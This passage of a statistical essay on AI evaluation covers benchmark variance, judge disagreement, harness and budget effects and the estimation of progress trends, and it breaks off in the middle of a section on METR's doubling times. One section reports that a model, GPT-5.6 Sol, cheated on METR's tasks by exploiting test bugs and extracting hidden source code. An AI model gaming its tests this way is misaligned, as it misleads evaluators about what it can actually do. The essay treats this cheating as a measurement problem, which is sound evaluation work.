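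Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead on the third is statistically significant. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 maths problems, while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, and by 2.7 on MGSM. The 95% interval for the HumanEval gap includes zero. On MGSM, correcting for both the grouping and the pairing gives a standard error of 1.7 points for the gap and a 95% interval from 0.7 points in Galleon's favour to 6.1 in Dreadnought's. An analyst who ignored both would calculate a standard error of about 1.2 points and call Dreadnought's lead significant.

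Miller also gives a formula for the number of independent questions that a paired comparison needs. To detect a gap of δ in 80% of tests, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap, the evaluator needs

n = 7.85 × (ω² + V(A)/K + V(B)/K)/δ²

where ω² is the variance across questions of the true difference between the models, V(A) and V(B) are the variances from the luck of a single run, and K is the number of runs per question. In his main example, luck plays no part and ω² is 1/9, so detecting a three-point gap takes about 969 questions. His stated assumptions (scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.5) actually give an ω² of 1/12 and about 727 questions. The figure of 969 fits a correlation of one third. Either way, a benchmark with a few hundred questions can't reliably detect gaps of two or three points.

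### When eight runs are worth little more than one

Running each question several times reduces the variance from luck but not the variance between questions. If a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the variance from luck averages 1/6. Miller calculates that in this case four runs per question halve the variance of the score, and unlimited runs remove only two-thirds of it. For a comparison on 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

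Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove luck with less computation. At that setting, the model always gives its most likely answer. On true-or-false questions, a model with the same even spread of success rates would always pass the questions it used to pass more than half the time and always fail the others. The variance between questions would triple to 1/4. That equals the total variance for a single run at the old temperature, but extra runs would no longer reduce the total. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score, in which case the evaluator is estimating a different quantity.

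Nguyen and Fithian found a great deal of redundancy in METR's runs. A system's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given how long the task takes people. Two tasks that both take people an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI, so a system that passes one of them once will probably pass it again.

The formula for grouped questions also applies here. If any two runs on a task have correlation r, then R runs are worth

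R/(1 + (R − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, eight runs are worth 8/(1 + 7 × 0.8) = 8/6.6, or about 1.2. Even unlimited runs would be worth only 1/0.8 = 1.25. The value of 0.8 is an illustration, not an estimate from METR's data, and the correlation depends on how much tasks differ. In the earlier example of a model that solves half its items with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, it is 0.04/0.21, or 0.19, and ten runs are worth 3.7.

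Suppose an evaluator has run 100 tasks once each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.8. Running each task seven more times, 700 runs in all, adds as much evidence about tasks in general as running 21 new tasks once each. The extra runs may still cost less if adding a task means writing it and paying people to attempt it.

METR's bootstrap already allows for this redundancy. It would be a mistake to treat more than a thousand runs of one system as that many independent pieces of evidence, because they come from only 228 tasks.

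### Six benchmarks and 4,000 models

Error bars from a single benchmark can't show how much a ranking would change on a different one. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this with data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, scored user-submitted models. Their variance analysis covers 4,281 models submitted by March 2025 and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction following. Each data point is one model's score on one benchmark.

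They treated four facets as random: the benchmark, the model's basic architecture, its contributor (roughly, the account that submitted it) and its deployment type, such as whether it was tuned for chat or merged from other models. In a second version, they added model size as a fixed effect whose strength could vary between benchmarks, contributors and so on. The first version gave these shares of the variance, with the interactions added together:

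| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Interactions that involve the benchmark | 14.8% |
| Other interactions | 12.5% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

The largest component mostly reflects differences in benchmark difficulty, and it doesn't affect the ranking when every model takes the same six benchmarks. The benchmark's interactions and the residual can change the ranking. Together they make up 29.8% of the variance, compared with 27.2% for lasting differences between kinds of model. If the whole residual counts as error, the generalizability coefficient is 27.2/(27.2 + 29.8), or 0.48, for a ranking based on one benchmark. For an average over six, it is 27.2/(27.2 + 29.8/6), or 0.85.

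These figures depend on treating the six benchmarks as a random sample of similar ones, although somebody chose them. The analysis also doesn't estimate the variance from questions or runs separately, so it can't show whether longer benchmarks would have helped.

Clustering looks harder in a separate analysis of individual questions than in Miller's examples. Hardy and colleagues fitted six statistical structures, most of which included a separate ability for each benchmark, a general ability, or both. Under all six, some pairs of questions were more closely related than the structure predicted, including pairs from different benchmarks. An evaluator who clusters by passage or by benchmark would miss such links, so her error bars would still be too narrow.

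When Hardy and colleagues ranked the leaderboard's models by estimated general ability instead of average score, only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%, but about 90% of that group stayed in the top 10%. The leaderboard is therefore reasonable evidence that a model is among the better ones, but very weak evidence that it is among the best few dozen.

The relationship between model size and score also varied across benchmarks, contributors and the other facets. The squared average slope was only 1.12 times the variance of the slopes, which gives a reliability of 0.53. So the average gain from size on these benchmarks poorly predicts the gain on a new one. The slope for general ability was much more stable, at 0.97 on a similar but not directly comparable index. This gives some support to people who follow trends, since they mostly care about what many benchmarks have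 in common. But statistical models with a general factor of this kind tend to overestimate it in human data, and nobody has established whether the same happens with AI.

### When more tasks stop helping

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, whose scores depend on a scaffold as well as a model. Its main data are 29,923 runs from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks in areas such as web browsing, programming and customer service.

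They treated models, tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks as random, but treated the benchmark as fixed when they analysed each one separately. They counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Repeated runs of the same model and scaffold on the same task were rare, so the residual includes run-to-run variation.

The generalizability coefficient depends on what is being ranked. For complete systems, meaning a model with a particular scaffold, it was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark. For models, if the ranking is meant to hold under other scaffolds, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the coefficient for models by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

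To see why, suppose a study uses B benchmarks with T tasks each, and S scaffolds. The coefficient for ranking models is V(model) divided by the sum of V(model) and the error variance, which is

V(model × benchmark)/B + V(model × scaffold)/S + V(model × benchmark × scaffold)/(BS) + V(model × task)/(BT) + V(residual)/(BTS)

Only the last two terms contain T. Squaring the paper's estimated standard deviations gives 0.608 for V(model) and, in the order of the formula, 0.270, 0.130, 0.303, 0.774 and 3.290 for the rest, all on the log-odds scale. These values give the following coefficients:

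| Design | Attempts per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 benchmark, 5 tasks, 1 scaffold | 5 | 0.29 |
| 1 benchmark, 126 tasks, 1 scaffold | 126 | 0.45 |
| 1 benchmark, unlimited tasks, 1 scaffold | Unlimited | 0.46 |
| 1 benchmark, 63 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 126 | 0.54 |
| 9 benchmarks, 14 tasks each, 1 scaffold | 126 | 0.73 |
| 9 benchmarks, 7 tasks each, 2 scaffolds | 126 | 0.80 |

Adding tasks helps a lot when there are only five, but hardly at all after about a hundred. By then most of the error comes from models that happen to suit this benchmark or scaffold, and more tasks of the same kind only measure that advantage more precisely. Spreading the same 126 attempts over nine benchmarks helps far more. Hardy and colleagues, whose calculation accounts for uncertainty in the variance components, project a similar rise at a fixed number of tasks, from 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that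 about 14 tasks per benchmark would reach 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

The scaffold figures are much less certain than the benchmark figures. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on a single benchmark. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the model-by-scaffold interaction runs from 0.05 to 0.61, so the gain from a second scaffold could be negligible or considerable. The argument for more benchmarks also depends on new ones being about as informative as the existing nine and requiring few resources to set up.

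### How far the evidence reaches

A generalizability coefficient also depends on which models are compared. If the models' abilities were spread twice as widely and the other components stayed the same, V(model) would quadruple, and the coefficient for one benchmark with unlimited tasks would rise from 0.46 to 0.78. The trend followers' argument relies on the same effect, because models released over several years differ more than the current leaders do. The coefficient doesn't include errors that affect all models alike, which leave a ranking unchanged but may distort a trend.

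The evidence therefore supports wider claims when the differences are large and the tasks are varied. A single benchmark with a thousand independent questions can show that one model is three points better than another on questions of that kind, but not that it is better at agent work in general. Even with the nine benchmarks combined, many neighbouring models in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* have close to an even chance of being in the wrong order.

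Some evidence suggests that results carry over to other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model ability with rankings on four agent benchmarks outside the main data, after removing two that overlapped. The average Kendall correlation was 0.79, meaning that about 89% of pairs of models were in the same order. For plain average scores it was 0.46, or about 73% of pairs. But three of the four comparisons had only six or seven models, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two methods included zero on all four benchmarks. These comparisons also can't show that the rankings hold for work that no benchmark covers.

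A better test would use fresh questions. The benchmark's makers would write down how they find, select and check questions, and a separate team would follow that procedure to produce a new set and run the same models on it. Suppose both sets have 400 independent questions and a model's true success rate is 70%. If the two sets come from the same population, the model's two scores should be within about 6.4 points of each other 95% of the time. The team would need to produce several new sets, because one that happened to be hard would lower every model's score, so testing 20 models on it would not give 20 independent checks.

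If scores on the old and new questions differed by about as much as the error bars predicted, this would be good evidence for the estimand camp's claim that evaluators can generalise within a well-defined population. If all the models did worse on the new questions by a similar amount, the old scores would be too high, perhaps because the models had seen the old questions in training, but the ranking would still hold. If the order changed more than the paired errors can explain, even the ranking would be specific to the old questions.

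None of these results would satisfy people who put construct validity first, because any flaw in the procedure would also affect the new questions. To satisfy them, the team would also have to run the models on a random sample of real work, such as requests from a company's logs, and check whether the benchmark scores predicted which models did better and by how much.

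## Are judges, scaffolds and scoring rules noise or part of the target?

A team can get different scores from the same models on the same questions by changing the judge, the scaffold or the rule for what counts as a pass. Evaluators can average over several versions of such a condition or specify one version in the estimand. Averaging makes sense when the versions are interchangeable, like two paraphrases of the same instruction. It makes less sense when people would choose between them, as a company does with scaffolds, because the average over a good scaffold and a bad one describes a setup that nobody uses.

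### Three judges and 141 answers

Messing found that judges are a hard case in his study of the safety benchmark AILuminate. He gave four models 36 test prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories such as hate speech and self-harm, and dropped three refusals, which left 141 answers. Three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) marked each answer as safe or unsafe eight times for every combination of five wordings of the judging instructions and three temperatures. This produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12.

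About 94% of the verdicts were "safe". On a linear scale, where each verdict counts as 0 or 1, the April 2026 version of the paper attributes 43.9% of the variance to disagreement between judges about particular answers, about 28% to chance variation in repeated verdicts, and about 18% to differences between answers. It attributes less than 5% each to the wording of the instructions and the temperature. The share for wording is probably too low, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, and they may resemble one another more than instructions from different researchers would.

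Messing's design study projects that doubling the number of answers would cut the variance of the average score by 38.7%, while relying on a single judge would raise it by 106%. Five more repeats would lower the variance by less than 0.1%. More answers help this much, even though disagreement between judges is the largest component, because the judges mostly agreed on the overall rate of safe answers and disagreed about which answers were safe. Disagreements of that kind average out over more answers.

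Calling this disagreement noise assumes that each answer has a correct label, which judges sometimes miss. Messing reports that the judges disagreed about whether some refusals were adequate. Two judges with different standards for an adequate refusal can both be consistent, and averaging their verdicts gives a compromise between those standards. Using stronger judges didn't reduce the item-by-judge share. In a separate check, it was 60.6% with three leading closed models as judges, compared with 23.8% for the original three judges and 28.3% for three open-weight models. People who put construct validity first would want the benchmark's makers to define an adequate refusal before adding judges.

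### Why a variance share doesn't carry over

When Messing reanalysed the same verdicts on a log-odds scale, the item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87%. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 99% to 99.9% covers the same distance as going from 50% to 91%. Because 94% of the verdicts were "safe", most of the data lie in the stretched region.

The model also fixes the variance from luck at π²/3, or 3.29 squared log-odds units. Luck made up 1.8% of the total on this scale, so the total must be about 183. The item-by-judge component, at 87% of that, is about 159, a standard deviation of 12.6. A shift of that size turns even odds into near certainty, so the judges were often almost perfectly consistent with themselves while contradicting one another. When a judge gives the same verdict on an answer 120 times, it is hard to tell from the data whether the log-odds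 are 6 or 12, so the 87% is imprecise. Messing uses the linear results for design studies because the formulas need variances on the scale of the average score, and warns against applying the shares to benchmarks with different rates of safe answers.

The share also depends on which cases the evaluator includes. Suppose two judges each give one verdict on 100 answers and disagree about six, with each judge calling three of the six unsafe. If both call the other 94 safe, practically all the variance comes from their disagreement. If ten of those safe answers are then replaced with ten that both judges call unsafe, the judges still disagree about the same six, but the share falls to about a quarter because the answers now differ in a way that both judges' verdicts reflect.

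Agreement statistics have the same problem. Cohen's κ corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judges agree on 94% of the answers in both sets. In the original set, each judge calls 97% of answers safe, so chance would produce 94.2% agreement and κ is −0.03. In the altered set, chance would produce 77.4% agreement and κ is 0.73. An evaluator should therefore report the variance components and the mix of cases along with any share or κ.

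Many evaluators don't even report κ. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. He chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. He adds that Cohen's κ is suitable only when the same two raters score every item. A rotating panel needs a different statistic, such as Fleiss' κ or Krippendorff's α.

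### When the scoring rule changes the sources of error

Messing got a very different result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that a program can mark against an answer key. He gave 200 questions to three models under five prompt wordings and three temperatures, eight times each. Differences between questions accounted for 43.4% of the variance, and another 20.6% came from differences in how well each model did on particular questions. The overall effect of prompt wording accounted for only 0.5%, though variation in that effect from question to question accounted for 7.6%.

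Based on his design study, he recommended using calls for new questions until all 200 had been used, and then for new wordings. With the same number of calls, this roughly halved the typical error compared with using a single wording. Running each question three times under one wording wasted two-thirds of the calls.

Changing the scoring rule can alter which source of error matters most, even with the same judges. In another of Messing's experiments, judges either rated the conservatism of political answers from 1 to 5 or picked the more conservative of two answers. Judges' general tendencies and their disagreements about particular items together accounted for about 15% of the variance in the ratings, but about 50% in the paired comparisons. In the pilot, the judges picked the second answer about 81% of the time. After Messing balanced the order and adjusted for position, the rate was still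 66%.

This seems to contradict Anand, who found that judges disagreed less in paired comparisons. But Anand studied whether judges favour different AI models, whereas Messing studied whether judges disagree about particular answers. Disagreements about particular answers can cancel out when an evaluator averages over many answers. Messing also cautions that his two setups differed in more than the scoring rule.

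Changing the scoring protocol can shift scores so much that an average across protocols isn't useful. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) compared four AI raters under two protocols and found that their mean scores shifted by between 22 and 46 points on a 100-point scale. The shifts differed so much between raters that a rater's severity under one protocol was a poor guide to its severity under the other. The estimand for this kind of score therefore needs to specify the protocol.

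Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found an even stronger dependence on how researchers ask the question. Hung used five methods to measure models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Of the variance that distinguished one model from another, 87.6% depended on the combination of model, method and outcome, and only 12.4% would remain if the method changed. Averaging over all five methods gave a generalizability coefficient of 0.35, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods. The study was done in a short research sprint and its main analysis covered only five models, so the exact figures may not replicate. Still, needing that many methods for a stable answer is a reason to doubt that they all measure the same preference.

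### Human raters

Replacing AI judges with people doesn't remove the problem, because people also differ in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, in a February 2026 paper cited by *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), take an item response theory approach to correcting human labels for such rater effects. A standard version of this approach, the many-facet Rasch model, adds a severity s(r) for each rater r to the model's ability a(m) and the item's difficulty d(i):

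log(p/(1 − p)) = a(m) − d(i) − s(r)

Suppose two AI models are equally good, and a rater of average severity would pass 70% of either model's answers. If a strict rater (s = 0.5) marks the first model and a lenient one (s = −0.5) marks the second, the pass rates will be about 59% and 79%, a gap of 20 points that comes entirely from the raters. To estimate the severities, the evaluator needs some answers that both raters have marked, or other raters whose marked answers overlap with theirs. Correcting for severity removes the effect of general harshness, but it doesn't settle disagreements about particular answers.

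Messing checked his AI judges by asking nine people which country, if any, each of 50 answers about state institutions favoured. Agreement between individuals was modest, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.38, but the reliability of all nine together was 0.85. AI pipelines with a single judge, wording and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80.2%. The AI verdicts always matched the human majority on the third of answers where they varied least, but did so 54.6% of the time on the third where they varied most.

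Averaging brought the verdicts closer to an independent standard, which is good evidence that some of the variation between judges on this task was noise. Some single pipelines still did better than the averaged verdicts, but a researcher would need the human labels to know which ones.

### Reporting the best of K configurations

A developer can also exploit variation that an evaluator ignores. Suppose she tests K configurations with the same true score and publishes only the best result. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected inflation is σ × e(K), where e(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution:

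e(K) = ∫ x × K × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ is the normal density, Φ is the probability of a draw below x, and the integral runs over all values of x. The last column below shows the inflation when σ is two percentage points.

| Configurations tested | e(K) | Expected inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

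Most of the gain comes from the first few configurations. In a simulation based on the political ratings, Messing found that the best of ten configurations scored 0.26 points too high on the scale from 1 to 5. He also considers 27 configurations, the number of private Llama 4 variants that Singh and colleagues documented in 2025 that Meta had tested before launch on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Messing puts e(27) at about 1.95 and says that the inflation would be roughly 40% larger than with ten configurations, but that value implies only 27%. The correct value is 2.00, which makes the inflation 30% larger, at about 0.34 points. An increase of 40% would take about 40 configurations.

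The formula doesn't show how much Meta's score was inflated. The variants may have differed in quality, in which case picking the highest scorer would have partly selected for a better model. A fresh test of the chosen variant would remove the inflation and keep any real improvement. "The best configuration the developer can find" is a reasonable estimand for customers who will get that configuration, if the developer uses one set of results to select it and reports a separate set.

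In Messing's simulation, eight prompt wordings with one judge reduced the inflation by 12%. Three judges with one wording reduced it by 30%, and three judges with five wordings reduced it by 46%. Adding judges helped more than adding wordings because differences in the judges' general severity were the largest source of exploitable variation in those ratings.

### Three horizons for one model

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule for scoring cheating made far more difference than the choice between neighbouring models usually does. METR (2026) tested the OpenAI model on its time-horizon suite in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same type of scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using forbidden strategies as cheating. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

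| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, compared with 6.5 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

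In the language clinical trials use for intercurrent events, counting cheating as failure is a composite strategy, and counting it as success is close to a treatment-policy strategy. This comparison is an interpretation, since METR doesn't describe the options in these terms. The treatment-policy horizon measures how well the model can satisfy METR's scoring program by any means, so it is a poor guide to useful work.

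Many readers probably want a hypothetical estimand, the model's horizon if it could not cheat, and none of METR's three numbers estimates it directly. Discarding the cheating runs is the shortcut that ICH warns against. Suppose a model would honestly solve 40 of 100 long tasks. It cheats on 50 of them and the scoring program accepts every attempt. The results depend on why it cheats:

| Success rate | Cheats only on tasks it can't solve | Cheats at random |
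|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts at every task | 40% | 40% |
| Cheating counted as failure | 40% | 20% |
| Cheating counted as success | 90% | 70% |
| Cheating runs discarded | 80% | 40% |

If the model cheats only when it is stuck, discarding the runs where it cheated removes mostly failures and doubles the apparent success rate, while METR's standard rule gives the right rate. If it cheats at random, discarding those runs gives the right rate and the standard rule underestimates it. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which pattern is closer to the truth, so METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

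Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, so it had to estimate the horizon mostly from shorter ones. This is why the interval's upper limit reached 11,400 hours on a suite with no task longer than 30 hours. Hung had a similar problem measuring preferences, because three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. The results therefore describe only models that answered the questions.

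The composite horizon is the most useful of the three for judging how much work the model can do, but it also depends on the test's wording. METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is sensible for a safety assessment, but it means the conclusion can't be used as independent evidence for the trend.

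### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, and scores them on how many actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for the same model under two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

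The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort as well, "max" and "high". The full results separate the effects:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At high reasoning effort, the harness made a difference of 45 points. Effort mattered a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the Provider Adapter, so an average over the two would not describe the effect of effort under either one.

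Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for keeping a model's reasoning. The official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces). OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because they match its own products. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but its argument is a good one for anyone who wants to know what those products can do.

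ARC Prize has a different reason for keeping the Standard harness. The harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, whereas the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize treats these as separate questions and will publish both scores. This is better than averaging them, because the average, 81%, would not measure performance under either setup.

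Comparisons between models are confusing when each model's score comes from a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% under the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% under the Standard harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of 55 points over Sol. The change of harness added another 37 points to the widely repeated comparison.

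### Instructions, time and tokens

The harness is only one of the choices a user makes. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had coding agents find and run specialist scientific models, for example to estimate the redshift of galaxies from images. They varied how much information the agent got, how it reasoned, how strongly they prompted it to check its work, how long it had (5, 10 or 20 minutes) and which of three sizes of Qwen3.5 it used. Together these choices gave 432 configurations for each of four tasks.

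Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. For a user who will give the agent many such tasks, this is noise to average over, and repeated runs are much more useful here than they were for Messing's judges. Of the configuration choices, information mattered most, ahead of time and model size. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. An evaluator who provides a full recipe is therefore testing a different job from one who provides only the task, and should say so in the estimand. The ranking of these effects also depends on the options tested. Three sizes of one model family differ less than models released years apart, so a wider range of models would probably have increased the model's share of the variance.

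Token budgets present the same choice. In a UK AI Security Institute study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget and the gain from allowing more than one submission. The two gains overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice.

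| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget (points) | Gain from resubmission (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
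| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from larger budgets varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about 1.4 problems. The gains on the programming tests were small partly because the budgets were already large.

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when it did not. A programmer with good automatic tests can provide such feedback, but someone with an open research question usually can't. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

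McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a function of the budget. For pass-or-fail tasks, their curve is

S(t) = share of runs that have produced a correct answer by the time they have used t tokens

This makes the budget part of the estimand but lets readers consider different budgets. They can see what a well-resourced user could achieve and what someone with little money could.

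Using the same budget for every model removes an obvious source of confusion from trend lines, but measured progress still depends on which budget is chosen, because a larger budget helps some models more than others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at relatively small budgets, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. Suppose a larger budget raises an old model's score from 20% to 22% and a new model's from 35% to 50%. The measured progress between them is then 15 points at the small budget and 28 at the large one.

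## Is the rate of progress, or a change in it, identified?

The token budget is one of the choices that affect measured progress between an old model and a new one. Some errors from these choices change the slope of a trend line, while others cancel when models are compared over several years. People who follow trend lines argue that most such errors cancel. The result also depends on which rate the analyst wants to estimate. Statisticians call a rate identified if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it, apart from sampling error.

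### Four slopes from five models

At least four quantities go by the name "the rate of progress". An analyst can follow all models, only the record-setters (models that beat every earlier score), one developer's successive models, or the best result available at a fixed cost. Suppose three developers release these five models, and we know each one's time horizon exactly:

| Developer | Year 1 | Year 2 |
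|---|---|---|
| A | 64 minutes, $10 per task | 128 minutes, $10 per task |
| B | 16 minutes, $1 per task | 64 minutes, $1 per task |
| C | No model | 512 minutes, $40 per task |

The record rises from 64 to 512 minutes, which is three doublings in a year. The geometric mean of all models rises from 32 to 161 minutes, or 2.3 doublings. Developer A gains one doubling and developer B gains two. A customer who can pay $1 per task gains two doublings, while a customer who can pay $10 gains one. The doubling time therefore ranges from 4 to 12 months depending on which of these is tracked, even with no measurement error.

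The slope through record-setting models suits concerns about what the most capable system could do. The slope through all models depends partly on what companies choose to sell, since releasing many small, cheap models would lower it. The slope within one developer's line of models is unaffected by changes in which companies are sampled, so it suits questions about how quickly that company is improving. The slope at fixed cost matters most to buyers, who have to specify what they can afford.

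METR's trend mainly describes state-of-the-art models. Of the 14 models that METR re-estimated for its January 2026 update, 11 had been state of the art. METR left out some others because they were so far behind the leaders that they were unlikely to change the trend.

Ho and colleagues also used record-setting models to estimate a rate of progress, with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They estimated that capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. By their formula for converting capability into time horizons, this means that time horizons double about every 4.1 months, with a range from 3.4 to 5.0 if the formula is exact. Their main text gives "around 5 months", but the calculation in their footnote gives about four.

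### Record-setters are partly lucky

A model can set a record because it is better or because its measurement error was favourable. Suppose three developers release equally good models in the same month, and each measured horizon has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The highest of the three will be about 0.42 doublings too high on average, because choosing the highest score favours positive errors, as it does when choosing the best of several configurations. Later models must then beat that inflated score, so a slightly better model with an unfavourable error will not count as a record and will be left out of the trend line.

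If the inflation is the same every year, it raises the trend line without changing its slope. But the number of serious competitors has grown. Suppose an analyst takes the best score at five dates half a year apart, and the number of equally good contenders rises from one at the first date to five at the last. The expected inflation then rises from 0 to 0.58 doublings, and a true slope of 3 doublings a year looks like 3.3. The slope is also overstated if the number of contenders stays constant but the errors get larger, as they do when models approach the upper limit of a task suite.

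Using all models avoids this selection but estimates a different quantity. An analyst who wants the slope for record-setters could use one set of runs to identify them and a second set, on different tasks, to measure them. Luck in the first set would then not affect the measured horizons.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose an analyst has five models released half a year apart, with a slope of 3 doublings a year. Each measured horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, which is close to what METR's intervals for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 imply. Let d(i) be the release date of model i in years, D the average date and y(i) the base-2 logarithm of its horizon. Least squares estimates the slope as

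slope = Σ (d(i) − D) × y(i) / Σ (d(i) − D)²

The dates are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 years from their average, so the squared distances sum to 2.5. The standard error of the slope is 0.5/√2.5 = 0.32 doublings a year. If the errors are normal and their size is known, the 95% interval for the slope is 2.4 to 3.6 doublings a year. The estimated doubling time is 12/3 = 4 months, with an interval of about 3.3 to 5.0. If the analyst instead estimated the size of the errors from the scatter of these five points and got 0.5, the interval would widen to about 3 to 6 months.

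An error that all five models share equally, such as human times that are all double their true values, moves the line up without changing its slope. The standard error of 0.32 is therefore too large if the models share part of their error. If half the variance in each model's error comes from task difficulty that affects all the models equally, only the other half affects the slope, and the standard error falls to 0.22.

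An error in a single model's estimate can change the slope, by an amount that depends on the model's date. Overstating the middle model by one doubling does not change the slope. Overstating the last by one doubling adds 1/2.5 = 0.4, so a measured slope of 3 would mean a true slope of 2.6 and a doubling time of 4.6 months. Errors that grow steadily are harder to notice. If each model is overstated by 0.1 doublings more than the one before, the slope is 0.2 too high, but the points lie no further from the line, so a close fit is not evidence against this kind of error.

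Extending the data from five models over two years to nine over four reduces the standard error of the slope from 0.32 to 0.13. Overstating the last model's result by one doubling then adds only 0.13 to the slope.

Detecting a change in the slope is harder because the analyst has to estimate two slopes and subtract one from the other. With five models in each of two separate two-year periods, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 doublings a year. She would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 1.25 doublings a year, which would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.8 months, but she would probably miss a 20% rise.

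### METR's doubling times

METR's January 2026 table gives doubling times for three periods, measured on both the old task suite (Time Horizon 1.0) and the new one (1.1). The last two columns below convert the 1.1 figures into yearly rates.

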